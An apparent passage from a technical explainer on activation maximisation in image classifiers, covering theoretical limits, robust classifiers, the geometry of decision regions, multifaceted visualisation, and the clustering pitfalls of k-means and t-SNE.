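### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could infer from a perfect optimised image. They considered a function *f*, such as a class probability, whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1. They assumed that the search finds the true maximum and minimum and reports both inputs and both values:

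$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max})$$

The task is to predict *f*(*x*) for other inputs. Without any cleverness, one can always guess the midpoint of $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no prediction rule *D* can guarantee anything better. For every function *f* in the family under study, there is another function *f′* in the same family with exactly the same Φ, for which

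$$\sup_x \left| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \right| \geq \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

This holds for neural networks in general and for networks trained in the usual way, by minimising the average error on examples. Even the easier task of predicting whether *f*(*x*) is closer to the maximum or the minimum has no guaranteed solution.

Different functions can have identical optimised images. For example, let $f = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $g = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Both functions reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. But for the image (1, 0), $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1. Nobody could tell from the optimised images which pixel matters more, even knowing that the function is a weighted sum. Among the function families considered, complete prediction was possible only for constant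 functions and straight-line functions of a single input.

These are worst-case results, so optimised images may still be informative about most networks that people train, and a user who also looks at photographs has more information than Φ alone provides. By itself, an optimised image establishes only that a particular input gets a particular value. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other methods and real examples.

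### Separating causes from accompaniments

*Feature Visualization* gives a reason to use extreme images that doesn't depend on their being typical. High-scoring photographs contain many things that happen to occur together, and a viewer can't tell which of them the network uses. Optimisation changes only what affects the score, so it can separate the causes of a response from "things that merely correlate with the causes".

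The fooling images support part of this. Photographs of starfish nearly always contain the shape as well as the colour, so testing whether colour alone is enough for a high starfish score requires something like an evolved image with orange, blue and no starfish. "Cause" here means a cause of the network's response, which may only accompany the object in the world, like the arm attached to the dumbbells in the 2015 images.

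But a pattern that is sufficient for a high score in a synthetic image isn't necessarily what produces the score in a photograph, and the layer comparison is some evidence that the two often differ. The image also doesn't show which of its own parts matter. Nguyen and colleagues had to erase parts of their images to find out, which meant measuring the score at new inputs. A causal claim is about such inputs, and the theorem shows that the maximum alone guarantees nothing about them.

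Olah and colleagues also acknowledge a trade-off in *Feature Visualization*. Without constraints, the search tends to produce noisy patterns that never occur in real life. A strong image prior gives more realistic pictures, but it may bring back the misleading correlations, and it becomes unclear which parts came from the network and which from the prior. The causal argument therefore weakens as the images become more realistic.

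In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can use optimised images in the way the argument suggests. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit in Inception-V1 and made two copies of each. They covered a square of one copy where this reduced the activation most, and a square of the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Some first saw nine optimised images for the unit, some saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, and some saw no reference images.

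On a task that directly tests knowledge of causes, participants were right about 67% of the time with optimised images and about 60% of the time with no images, where guessing would give 50%. Optimised images gave them no measurable advantage over photographs or a mixture of the two. However, the task involved hidden units rather than class scores, and the photographs were extreme examples too.

### Class images from robust classifiers

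The noisy patterns that appear without an image prior are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that nonetheless alter a network's label. Adversarial training is the standard defence. At each training step, an inner search finds the small change δ to each image that most increases the classifier's error *L*, and the weights θ then adjust to reduce the error on the changed image:

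$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y; \theta) \right]$$

Researchers call the resulting classifiers robust. Imperceptible changes to an image have little effect on their output, so a search for a high score has to make visible changes.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) maximised single features in the second-to-last layer of adversarially trained networks, using no image prior. The search produced recognisable patterns whether it started from noise or from photographs, and each feature gave the same concept from different starting images. In ordinary networks of the same design, the results often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. The absence of a prior strengthens the causal argument, because whatever appears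 in the picture comes from the starting image or the network.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) did the same for whole classes. They fitted a Gaussian to the training images of a class, drew a random starting image from it, and changed that image to reduce the classifier's error for the class while keeping it within a fixed distance of the start. Many of the results look like photographs of the class. The method still relies partly on an image prior, because the Gaussian supplies realistic colours and layout and the distance limit preserves some of them.

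These images score well on one common measure of quality and poorly on another. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier labels each image confidently and the whole set covers many classes. On ImageNet the robust classifier's images scored 259, higher than the 233 for BigGAN, then the leading image generator. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the distributions of network features in generated and real images, and lower is better. The robust classifier got 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4, so the robust classifier's images, though recognisable, are as a group still some way from real photographs. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to raise other classifiers' confidence as well.

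### Recognisable but not yet typical

A simplified version of the two-cluster example shows why robust training does not have to move the maximum to the data. With only the second coordinate, class A is centred on 2 and class B on −2, both with variance 1, and the log-odds are $4x_2$. If an adversary may move each training point by up to 1, it moves every point towards the other class. The two centres are then effectively at 1 and −1, and the best score proportional to $x_2$ becomes $2x_2$. This score is half as sensitive to $x_2$, but it still rises without limit as $x_2$ increases. The ReLU theorem also applies to robust networks as well as ordinary ones.

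Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, plotted the score around a CIFAR-10 photograph by changing the photograph in two random directions. For an ordinary network, the photograph had a low score and the high-scoring area lay elsewhere. For a robust network, the surface was flatter and higher around the photograph, which helps to explain why the search ends at better images, but the peak was still off to one side. The plot covers only two of 3,072 dimensions. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, compared distributions of class scores on the same dataset. In robust classifiers, the scores of photographs and their adversarial versions overlapped almost completely, but the scores of generated and real images overlapped much less than in networks also trained to model the data.

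Recent comparisons with people also suggest that robustness does not fully solve the problem. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) altered photographs in ways that left a network's response largely unchanged. People recognised the images from robust networks more easily than those from ordinary networks, but the gap narrowed when the method altered deeper layers.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. They made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about 50% of the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The 50% figure shows only that no classifier did much better than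 the others, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with the person on every trial and the average has to be 50%. A fairer figure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

Reznik and colleagues searched through a generator partly because earlier searches over raw pixels, which looked for small images on which robust classifiers disagreed, often produced pictures that people couldn't recognise. Those pictures show that the images a robust classifier assigns to a class still include some that people wouldn't put in that class. They don't show that the inputs that maximise a robust classifier's class score are unrecognisable, because making two classifiers disagree is a harder demand than maximising one score.

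*Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addressed atypicality more directly. It combined ordinary adversarial training with training the same network to distinguish real images from images found by its own search. The search starts from unrelated images and changes them to raise a combined score for all classes, $\log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$. Training then lowers that score for the resulting images and raises it for real ones. This resembles the fooling-image class of 2014, except that the network gets new images throughout training instead of in a few separate rounds. On ImageNet, at 256 by 256 pixels, the network's images matched or surpassed those of several dedicated generators, including two diffusion models. Robustness alone had not achieved this, so the extra training on what real images look like seems to matter a great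 deal.

None of this makes a single search reveal more than one facet. Engstrom and colleagues found the same concept from every starting point, which helps identify a feature but doesn't reveal variety. Santurkar and colleagues say that maximising a class score is deterministic and that diversity has to come from random starting images. They suggest fitting several Gaussians per class to better capture the distinct kinds within it.

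Yin and colleagues' method doesn't remove this dependence either. They show that in the ideal case the class score of a real image equals $\log p(y \mid x)$, the logarithm of its class probability, however common or rare the image is. An unmistakable red pepper and an unmistakable green one would then both score almost 0, the highest score possible for a real image. The score would no longer favour one facet over the other, so the pepper's colour in the final image would depend on where the search began.

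## Whether a class with several facets is one region or many

The number of facets a class has does not determine how many separate regions of input space the classifier assigns to it. Bell peppers may be red or green, but the inputs classified as bell peppers need not form two separate regions, one for each colour. One maximising input per region would therefore not necessarily show every facet.

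A facet is a cluster of real inputs, while an island, or component, is a part of the class region itself. Two points in the region belong to the same component exactly when a continuous path connects them without leaving the region.

The two-cluster example has two facets but only one component. Its score for class A is log cosh(3$x_1$) + 4$x_2$ − 4.5, so A's region is everything above the curve

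$$x_2 = \frac{4.5 - \log\cosh(3x_1)}{4}$$

This curve peaks at a height of 1.125. The region is connected, because from any point in it one can go straight up past that height, then across, then straight down to any other point without leaving it. It is not convex, because some straight lines between its points leave it. The points (3, −0.9) and (−3, −0.9) both score 0.2 and belong to A, but their midpoint (0, −0.9) scores −8.1 and belongs to B. A path that bends through (0, 2) joins the two outer points within A, because the score on each half of the path changes steadily between 0.2 and 3.5 and never drops below zero.

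A class with only one cluster can also have a region made of separate parts. Suppose each input is a single number, and two equally common classes both follow Gaussians centred on 0, A with variance 4 and B with variance 1. B is denser near 0, and A is denser beyond about 1.36 in either direction. A's region therefore has two separate parts, and the most probable member of A, at 0, lies in B's region.

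Facets show up in the density of a class's members. In the two-cluster example, the points where members of A are at least half as dense as at a cluster centre form two separate patches. The patches merge, at (0, 2), only when the required density is lowered to about 1/45 of the peak. The classifier's labels don't show this gap, because the classifier assigns both patches and the whole straight line between the cluster centres to A.

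### One convex piece in the last hidden layer

In the last hidden layer, we can prove that every class region is a single piece. If *h* is the list of values in that layer, the score of class *k* is $w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $w_k$ holds the class's weights and $b_k$ is a constant, the bias. So *h* belongs to class *j* if, for every other class *k*,

$$(w_j - w_k) \cdot h + (b_j - b_k) > 0$$

If two feature vectors *h* and *h′* both satisfy this, so does any mixture *th* + (1 − *t*)*h′* with *t* between 0 and 1. The left-hand side for the mixture is *t* times its value for *h* plus (1 − *t*) times its value for *h′*, which is positive because both values are positive. The region therefore contains the whole line segment between *h* and *h′*, so it is convex.

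If the biases are all zero, multiplying *h* by a positive number scales the left-hand side by the same number, so its sign doesn't change. The region is then a cone, which contains the entire ray from the origin through each of its points. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, describe an ImageNet classifier this way, leaving out the biases. They clustered the features of training images within a class's cone, found groups that differed in scale, angle, colour or content, and visualised them. Several facets can therefore share one connected region.

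Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured something close to this difference. In each layer, they linked every data point to its ten nearest neighbours, whatever their class. For pairs of points with the same predicted label, they found the shortest route along these links and recorded what share of the points on it also had that label. In the last layer, where a straight line between two such points never leaves the region, the average share was below 100%, sometimes well below.

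Tětková and colleagues point out that a convex region can get a low score on this measure if its members form isolated groups that are linked only through another class. Separate facets might produce this pattern. But sparse data can also lower the score, and their image test had only 50 photographs per class, so we can't infer the number of facets from a low score.

### Why the proof fails for pixels

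The last layer is linear in its features, which are themselves nonlinear in the pixels. For example, the small ReLU network that approximates the two-cluster score has four features, which are ReLUs applied to 3$x_1$, −3$x_1$, 4$x_2$ and −4$x_2$. Its score is the sum of the first three features minus the fourth, minus 5.19.

| Input | Features | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −0.9) | (9, 0, 0, 3.6) | 0.2 |
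| (−3, −0.9) | (0, 9, 0, 3.6) | 0.2 |
| None | (4.5, 4.5, 0, 3.6) | 0.2 |
| (0, −0.9) | (0, 0, 0, 3.6) | −8.8 |

The third row is the midpoint of the first two feature vectors. It belongs to A, as the proof requires, but no input produces it, because 3$x_1$ and −3$x_1$ cannot both be positive. The midpoint of the two *inputs* has quite different features, shown in the last row, and belongs to B.

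A network can also fold the input space so that one convex region in the features corresponds to several pieces of the input. Leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small number instead of replacing them with 0, are enough to do this. Suppose the input is a single number *x* and the network applies one leaky ReLU to *x* and another to −*x*, with a multiplier of 0.1. The two outputs add up to 0.9|*x*|. If the network assigns class A whenever this sum exceeds 0.9, A's region in the features is a half-plane, which is convex. In the input space, A's region has two separate pieces, everything below −1 and everything above 1.

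In larger ReLU networks, a class region is a union of many flat-sided convex pieces, as the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains. These pieces may form one connected component or several.

### A theorem about width

The folding network has one input and two hidden units, so its hidden layer is wider than its input. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that this extra width is essential for a large family of networks. Let *d* be the number of input values and $n_1, \ldots, n_{L-1}$ the widths of the hidden layers. The theorem requires that no layer is wider than the one before:

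$$d \geq n_1 \geq n_2 \geq \ldots \geq n_{L-1}$$

The weight matrix of every hidden layer must have full rank, meaning that the layer's units combine their inputs in independent ways. The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, must be continuous and strictly increasing, and its outputs must cover all real numbers. Under these conditions every class region is connected, whether or not the network has been trained.

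The proof starts from the convex region in the last hidden layer and works back to the input. A connected set stays connected when the activation function is undone, because the function's inverse is continuous. It also stays connected when the weights are undone, as long as the layer is no wider than the one before. Each point in the layer then comes from a flat set of points in the previous layer, and these flat sets together form a connected set. If the layer is wider, the weights reach only a flat slice of it, and the part of a connected set that lies in that slice can be in several pieces.

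A class's region can be disconnected when the theorem's conditions are not met. Leaky ReLUs satisfy the conditions on the activation function, but ordinary ReLUs do not, because they are not strictly increasing. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein constructed a ReLU network with two inputs and two units in each hidden layer whose region for one class is disconnected. They also trained a network with two inputs and three leaky ReLUs, one more than the theorem allows, and it learned a disconnected region.

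The theorem does not cover most ImageNet classifiers. CaffeNet, for example, uses ReLUs, and its first layer has more than 250,000 values for an input of about 150,000.

Where the theorem does apply, the path between two facets may run through images that look like another class. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein made one class by rotating a single handwritten "1" by up to 5 degrees either way, and another by rotating it 15 to 20 degrees to the left or right. The second class therefore has two facets, with the first class between them. They trained a network with 784 leaky ReLUs, as many as the image has pixels, until it made no errors on the training images. By the theorem, its regions had to be connected, and they found a path from the left-leaning facet to the right-leaning one. The network gave every image they checked along the path the tilted label with high confidence, although the images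 in between looked like the upright class.

They regard such paths as a weakness that an attacker could use, and recommend making at least one layer wider than the input. Real data may not need disconnected regions, though. In *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, networks much narrower than their input learned to classify every training image in MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, and a dataset of handwritten letters.

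The same paper proves that in networks no wider than their input, including ReLU networks, every component of a class region extends without limit. It also gives an example of a region that is disconnected within a bounded box of inputs. In the two-cluster example, if $x_2$ could not exceed 1, as a pixel value cannot exceed 255, no path could pass over the top of the curve and A's region would split in two, separating its facets. A path through arbitrary arrays of numbers therefore doesn't guarantee a path through valid images.

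### Paths between photographs

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for paths between pairs of images that share a label in CaffeNet, such that the label stays the same along the path. Their algorithm first takes the midpoint, the pixel-by-pixel average of the two images. If the midpoint has a different label, the algorithm looks for the smallest change that restores the original label and moves the midpoint there. It then checks sample points along the straight segments joining the midpoint to the two images. If any of these points has the wrong label, it repeats the procedure on each segment.

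The search covered 1,000 pairs of images of each of three kinds. In the first kind, both images were photographs that CaffeNet gave the same label. In the second, the second image was a photograph of something else, with a small adversarial change that made CaffeNet give it the first photograph's label. In the third, the second image was random noise with a similar change. The search found a path between the two images every time, and the paths were nearly straight.

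These results are good evidence that at least most of what CaffeNet classifies as a puma is a single component. If even 0.3% of pairs of a given kind had no connecting path, 1,000 successes in a row would be unlikely. But every pair included a photograph, so the test could easily have missed a small piece of the region far from all photographs and from the altered images.

Fawzi and colleagues found that the regions were not convex. When they mixed two photographs from the same region in random proportions, the mixture stayed in the region about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually left it. An average of many members is therefore a poor picture of the class, since the network may not assign it to the class.

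Two images also don't necessarily share a facet just because the straight line between them stays in the class's region. In the two-cluster example, nearly nine in ten straight lines from a random member of the left cluster to a random member of the right cluster stay in A's region.

Other experiments show that a single connected region can contain very different images. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) used GoogLeNet to generate two images for "golf ball", one that partly resembled a golf ball and one that looked like noise. After adjusting a single midpoint, they could join the two by a path along which the class probability stayed above 99.9%. They also found such paths in a network with random weights, though there the path needed four straight segments. They conjecture that the regions are connected mostly because a high-dimensional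 space offers so many ways around any obstacle. Their argument is a proof sketch that treats the outputs in neighbouring small cubes of the input space as independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If they are right, a connected region is little evidence of what a network has learned about the class.

In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) changed a photograph of a goose step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step they removed the part of the change that would most affect the goose probability, and added a small correction to keep that probability high. People would call the final image a terrier, but the network still classified it as a goose.

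Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated this with about 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and five targets for each. On an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the probability of the original class averaged 0.96 along the straight lines from the photographs to the final images, but only 0.56 across the triangles between a photograph and two of its final images. They describe the region as star-shaped, with long arms reaching from the goose towards images of every other class they tried. The region contains near-copies of photographs of terriers and meerkats as well as the geese.

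### Filling loops with surfaces

A connected region can still have a hole, as a ring does. A loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring. A region is simply connected if it is in one piece and every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region, or equivalently if it is in one piece and each loop can be filled by a surface inside the region. Swaminathan and Akgün tested for such surfaces in image classifiers.

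For each class, they took four images with the same predicted label and joined them into a loop, using the kind of path that Fawzi and colleagues used. They stretched a four-sided patch across the loop and checked the labels on a grid of points. If any label was wrong, they divided the patch into four, moved any new interior corners with the wrong label back into the region, and checked again. A patch also passed if its four corners had the right label and differed by at most about half a grey level per pixel.

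They tested one loop for each of 1,000 classes on six ImageNet networks and filled all 6,000. The share of loops that needed no subdivision ranged from 6.5% on DenseNet-121 to 41.5% on Swin-T, so most of the surfaces had to bend or at least be checked in smaller pieces. Sixty-one of the loops came from later runs, 37 of them with replacement images, because the original run had stopped on unsuitable images or left no output.

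They also tested whether the method could detect a hole by trying it on an artificial region with a known hole. The method correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, but it missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a grey level or less and filled the loop.

Training seems to make the regions simpler. On CIFAR-100, the method filled all 2,000 loops for two trained networks. Networks with random weights give almost every image the same label, so Swaminathan and Akgün adjusted them by subtracting each class's average score over the test images from its score. The method filled 877 of 1,520 loops for these adjusted networks. It reached its limit on subdivision for the other 643, which doesn't prove that no surface exists. The adjustment also changes the class regions, so training may not account for the whole difference.

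Even the successful surfaces are not proofs, because the method checks only a finite number of points. When the researchers examined two of the finished surfaces more closely, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label. The points inside a surface also need not look like photographs. The loops could pass through several facets of a class, but the researchers did not sort the images by facet, and filling a loop does not show whether it passes through more than one.

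### Choosing representatives

The experiments rule out the simple plan of finding the components of a class region and showing one image from each. In the networks tested so far, this would probably give only one image for most classes, however many facets they had.

Even if a class occupies one connected region, one image may not be enough to represent it, and searches may end in different places. In the two-cluster example with λ = 1, the region is connected, but a search ends on the side where it starts because the penalised score dips between its two peaks.

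The points on a path between two facets aren't good representatives either. They have the right label, but they may be as rare as (0, 2) in the example or look like a different class. Averaging the members' features in the last hidden layer keeps the label, because the class's region there is convex. But the average of a red pepper's features and a green pepper's may fall between the two clusters, and there may be no image that produces it.

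Representatives of the facets therefore have to come from where real members of the class are dense, and finding where that is requires data as well as the classifier. The right number of representatives depends partly on how finely one divides the data. Red and green peppers might count as two facets, or as four if whole and sliced peppers form separate clusters.

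## Starting the search from one cluster at a time

The classifier's own features can help find where the members of a class are dense. Wei and colleagues grouped a class's training images by their features in the last hidden layer, then altered the gradient so that the search produced a separate picture for each group. A simpler method from the following year changes only the image from which the search starts.

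### Fixing which units are on

The network that Wei and colleagues studied has two hidden layers of ReLUs between its convolutional layers and its class scores. During backpropagation, a ReLU with a positive input passes the gradient on unchanged and one with a negative input blocks it, so each unit works like a switch. The gradient of the score for class *c* is then a product of weight matrices and switches:

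$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} = w_c^{\top} M_7 W_7 M_6 W_6 M_5 \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial I}$$

The matrices $W_6$ and $W_7$ hold the weights of the two hidden layers, and $w_c$ holds the weights of the class. Each mask *M* has a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every one that is off, and Φ is the output of the convolutional layers.

Normally the current image determines the masks, so units that respond to different kinds of orange can be on at the same time. Wei and colleagues argue that the class images of 2013 were composites because the search could use all the weights at once. They instead fixed $M_7$, the mask of the last hidden layer, to the mask of one cluster throughout the search, so only units active for that kind of orange could contribute. For both "orange" and "pool table", they show images made this way in two visibly different styles, next to photographs of the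 same style.

The small ReLU network that approximates the two-cluster score shows what the masks do. Its four units respond to 3$x_1$, −3$x_1$, 4$x_2$ and −4$x_2$, and the last one lowers the class A score. At the centre of the right-hand cluster, (3, 2), the units for 3$x_1$ and 4$x_2$ are on and the other two are off. If the units are held in these states, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. With λ = 1, every search ends at (1.5, 2), even one that starts in the left-hand cluster. If all four units are held on instead, the 3$x_1$ and −3$x_1$ terms cancel, so the gradient is (0, 8) and the search ends at (0, 4), halfway between the facets.

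Fixing the masks also changes what the search maximises. With the right-hand cluster's mask, the network gives the centre of the left-hand cluster a score of −6.2, although its real score is 11.8. Pictures made this way therefore need to be checked with the unaltered classifier.

Masks can also restrict the search to part of the image. The last convolutional layer has a 6 by 6 grid of positions, and Wei and colleagues used $M_5$ to switch off all but a few of them. For "terrier", every position gave much the same dog's head. For "monastery", the top of the image gave domes, the middle gave windows and the bottom gave doors. Domes and doors are parts of one building, not separate facets, so a picture of several different things is not always a blend of facets.

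In another experiment, Wei and colleagues used masks that switched off a random half of the units in both hidden layers. They combined two of these masks with two random starting images and found that the mask affected the style of the result more than the starting image did. The random masks did not come from clusters of photographs, so the variety must already have been present in the weights. But a random mask need not correspond to any real kind of orange.

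### Ten starting images per class

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) point out in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that the masks had revealed only two facets per class and offered no systematic way to find the rest. They suspected that an ordinary search for "bell pepper" goes wrong because nothing specifies which facet to draw, so different areas of the image develop into fragments of different peppers. A blurred picture of one facet, used as the starting image, might prevent this. Their method takes one class of CaffeNet at a time:

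1. Pass all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 features in the last hidden layer (fc7).
2. Reduce these to 50 values per photograph with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the features vary most.
3. Place the photographs in a two-dimensional plot with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep close neighbours together.
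4. Divide the plot into *k* = 10 groups with a clustering algorithm called k-means.
5. For each group, average the 15 photographs nearest to its centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation from each average.

Averaging photographs fades the details they do not share. If the details of 15 photographs are unrelated, averaging reduces their contrast to about a quarter (one over the square root of 15) but preserves a common colour or background. The researchers also tried averages of 1, 50, 100 and 200 photographs and judged that 15 worked best, but did not publish those comparisons. Groups contain about 130 photographs on average, so most have fewer than 200.

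The search uses two image priors. After every gradient step, the program replaces the image with a similar one that has less total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ. The program also works on a canvas of 272 by 272 pixels and gives the network a different random 227 by 227 crop at each step, a technique called jitter.

### Bell peppers and grocery stores

The ten pictures for "bell pepper" include a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, some yellow ones, and green peppers on the plant, on a cutting board and against a dark background. For "grocery store", the search produced pictures of rows of differently coloured produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of a shop seen from its car park. The background colours vary with the scene, whereas earlier methods tended to give much the same ones for every class.

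CaffeNet ranked "custard apple" first for one of the grocery store pictures and "fig" first for another, with "grocery store" second both times. Nguyen and colleagues explain that many training photographs of grocery stores show little except rows of fruit, so the network learns to give such images both labels. Like the hartebeest image that scores higher for "impala", these two maximising inputs lie outside the region of the class they were made for.

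The researchers also tested searches that started between two facets. They chose two photographs of the same class from different clusters, made eight blends that changed gradually from one to the other, and started a search from every image in the series. For "ostrich", one photograph showed a large head against a blue sky and the other showed birds on a grassy plain. The results showed one type of scene or the other, with no hybrids.

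In the two-cluster example with λ = 1, a search that starts from a blend of the two cluster centres also ends on the side of whichever centre makes up more than half of the blend.

In the real network, the switch did not always occur where the proportions would suggest. One "fishing reel" series ran between a photograph of a fisherman by the water and one of a fish on grass. The first two starts, one of them an unblended photograph, led to a close-up of a reel, a common facet of the class but unlike either photograph. The fisherman appeared only from the third start onwards, and the researchers do not know why. Searches from the other end added more fish instead of reels, although they were maximising the fishing reel score.

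### Facets that disappear during the search

One of the ten bell pepper clusters contains stuffed peppers, but the search from its average did not produce a proper picture of a stuffed pepper. Even starting the search from a single photograph of a stuffed or cut pepper led to what looks like a whole pepper.

Nguyen and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Stuffed and whole peppers share features such as colour and shiny skin, so the starting point may not direct the search strongly enough towards stuffed ones. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with bell peppers. Or whole peppers may be so much more common that the search moves towards them from almost any starting point.

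In the two-cluster example, unequal numbers are enough to make a facet disappear. Suppose a fraction *q* of class A belongs to the left-hand cluster and the rest to the right-hand one. The peaks of the penalised score then satisfy

$$3\tanh(3x_1 + c) = 2\lambda x_1, \qquad c = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

As *q* shrinks, the left-hand peak moves towards the dividing line between the two sides until the two meet and vanish, leaving only the right-hand peak. This happens when *q* falls below about 0.6% with λ = 1, or about 19% with λ = 2. Below that threshold, even a search that starts at the exact centre of the left-hand cluster ends on the right.

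The classifier still recognises the smaller cluster when *q* is 19%, giving its centre a score of 10.8 and a probability of almost exactly 1. A facet can therefore be missing from the pictures because it is uncommon and the penalty is heavy. This makes the missing stuffing weak evidence that CaffeNet doesn't use it. A more direct test would be to cover the stuffing in real photographs and measure the change in the score.

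Nguyen and colleagues also applied their method to hidden units. For each unit, they clustered the 1,000 photographs that activated it most, out of 50,000 the network had not trained on. In the two layers just before the class scores, very different starting images often led to the same picture. For one unit, the search produced a yellow dog whether it started from a white photocopier or a truck. For another, it produced something like a turtle wearing goggles, even from averages of human faces or cars. In preliminary trials, a penalty for moving away from the starting image's features did not help.

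This is better evidence of a single dominant peak than the agreement Erhan and colleagues found among noise images, because the starting images were so different. But the unit with the goggled turtle also responds strongly to photographs of sharks, scuba divers, bells and trucks. The researchers suggest it may respond to a round outline that many of these share, or may combine several unrelated concepts. They used two methods that highlight the pixels responsible for an activation, but neither settled the question.

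### K-means finds groups in any data

K-means starts with *k* provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the average squared distance from a point to its nearest centre. The user chooses *k*, and the algorithm divides the data into that many groups even if the data contain no clusters.

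The best possible divisions of the two classes in the worked example are easy to calculate:

| Points | k | Average squared distance to the nearest centre |
|---|---|---|
| Class A (two clusters) | 1 | 11.0 |
| Class A (two clusters) | 2 | 2.0 |
| Class A (two clusters) | 4 | 1.4 |
| Class B (one cluster) | 1 | 2.0 |
| Class B (one cluster) | 2 | 1.4 |

With *k* = 2, the algorithm cuts class B's only cluster in half, and the distance falls by about a third. With *k* = 4, it does the same to each of class A's two clusters. A smaller distance is therefore not evidence that a division is real, although the much larger fall for class A from *k* = 1 to *k* = 2 is a good sign that it has two clusters. If the colours of peppers ranged continuously from green to red, k-means with *k* = 10 would return ten shades, and the ten resulting pictures could easily be mistaken for ten facets.

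*Clustering without clusters* (2026), a paper on recordings of electrical activity in the brain, compares k-means with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that identifies densely packed groups of points. HDBSCAN can find one cluster or none, and it can leave points unassigned.

For activation maximisation, using too many groups does less harm than using too few. In the worked example with λ = 1, ten starting points from within the clusters would lead to only two distinct results, and the duplicates would show that most of the groups were unnecessary. With *k* = 1, the only starting point would be the class average, (0, 2), and the search would never leave it. Counting distinct results is harder with images, because two pictures of the same facet differ in detail.

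### What t-SNE can distort

The k-means step uses distances in the t-SNE plot, so any distortion in the plot can affect the facets. To make the plot, t-SNE turns the distances between points into probabilities that point *i* would choose point *j* as a neighbour:

$$p_{j \mid i} = \frac{e^{-\lVert x_j - x_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\lVert x_k - x_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}}$$

It sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points in the plane so that a similar set of probabilities, calculated from distances in the plot, matches the original set as closely as possible.

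Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities and the plot stay the same. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this fact to show that you can't tell from the plot how strongly the data are clustered. They measure this strength with the silhouette score. For each point, the score is the average distance to the nearest other cluster minus the average distance within the point's own cluster, divided by the larger of the two.

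If points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 3 apart, the silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76 and lowers the score to 0.004. The groups are then barely distinguishable, but t-SNE would draw the same plot. Bergam and colleagues prove that the silhouette score of any clustered dataset can shrink by any factor in this way without changing the plots t-SNE can produce. They also found that t-SNE often draws distant outliers as part of a cluster, so an odd or mislabelled pepper photograph could end up inside a facet.

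Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE can find well-separated clusters. But *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) reports that real datasets often violate the assumptions behind such guarantees, and gives examples of clusters that t-SNE plots fail to show. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how well separated their ten groups were in the original 4,096 features. A silhouette score calculated from those features would have helped to tell real facets from arbitrary divisions.

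### Choosing the number of groups

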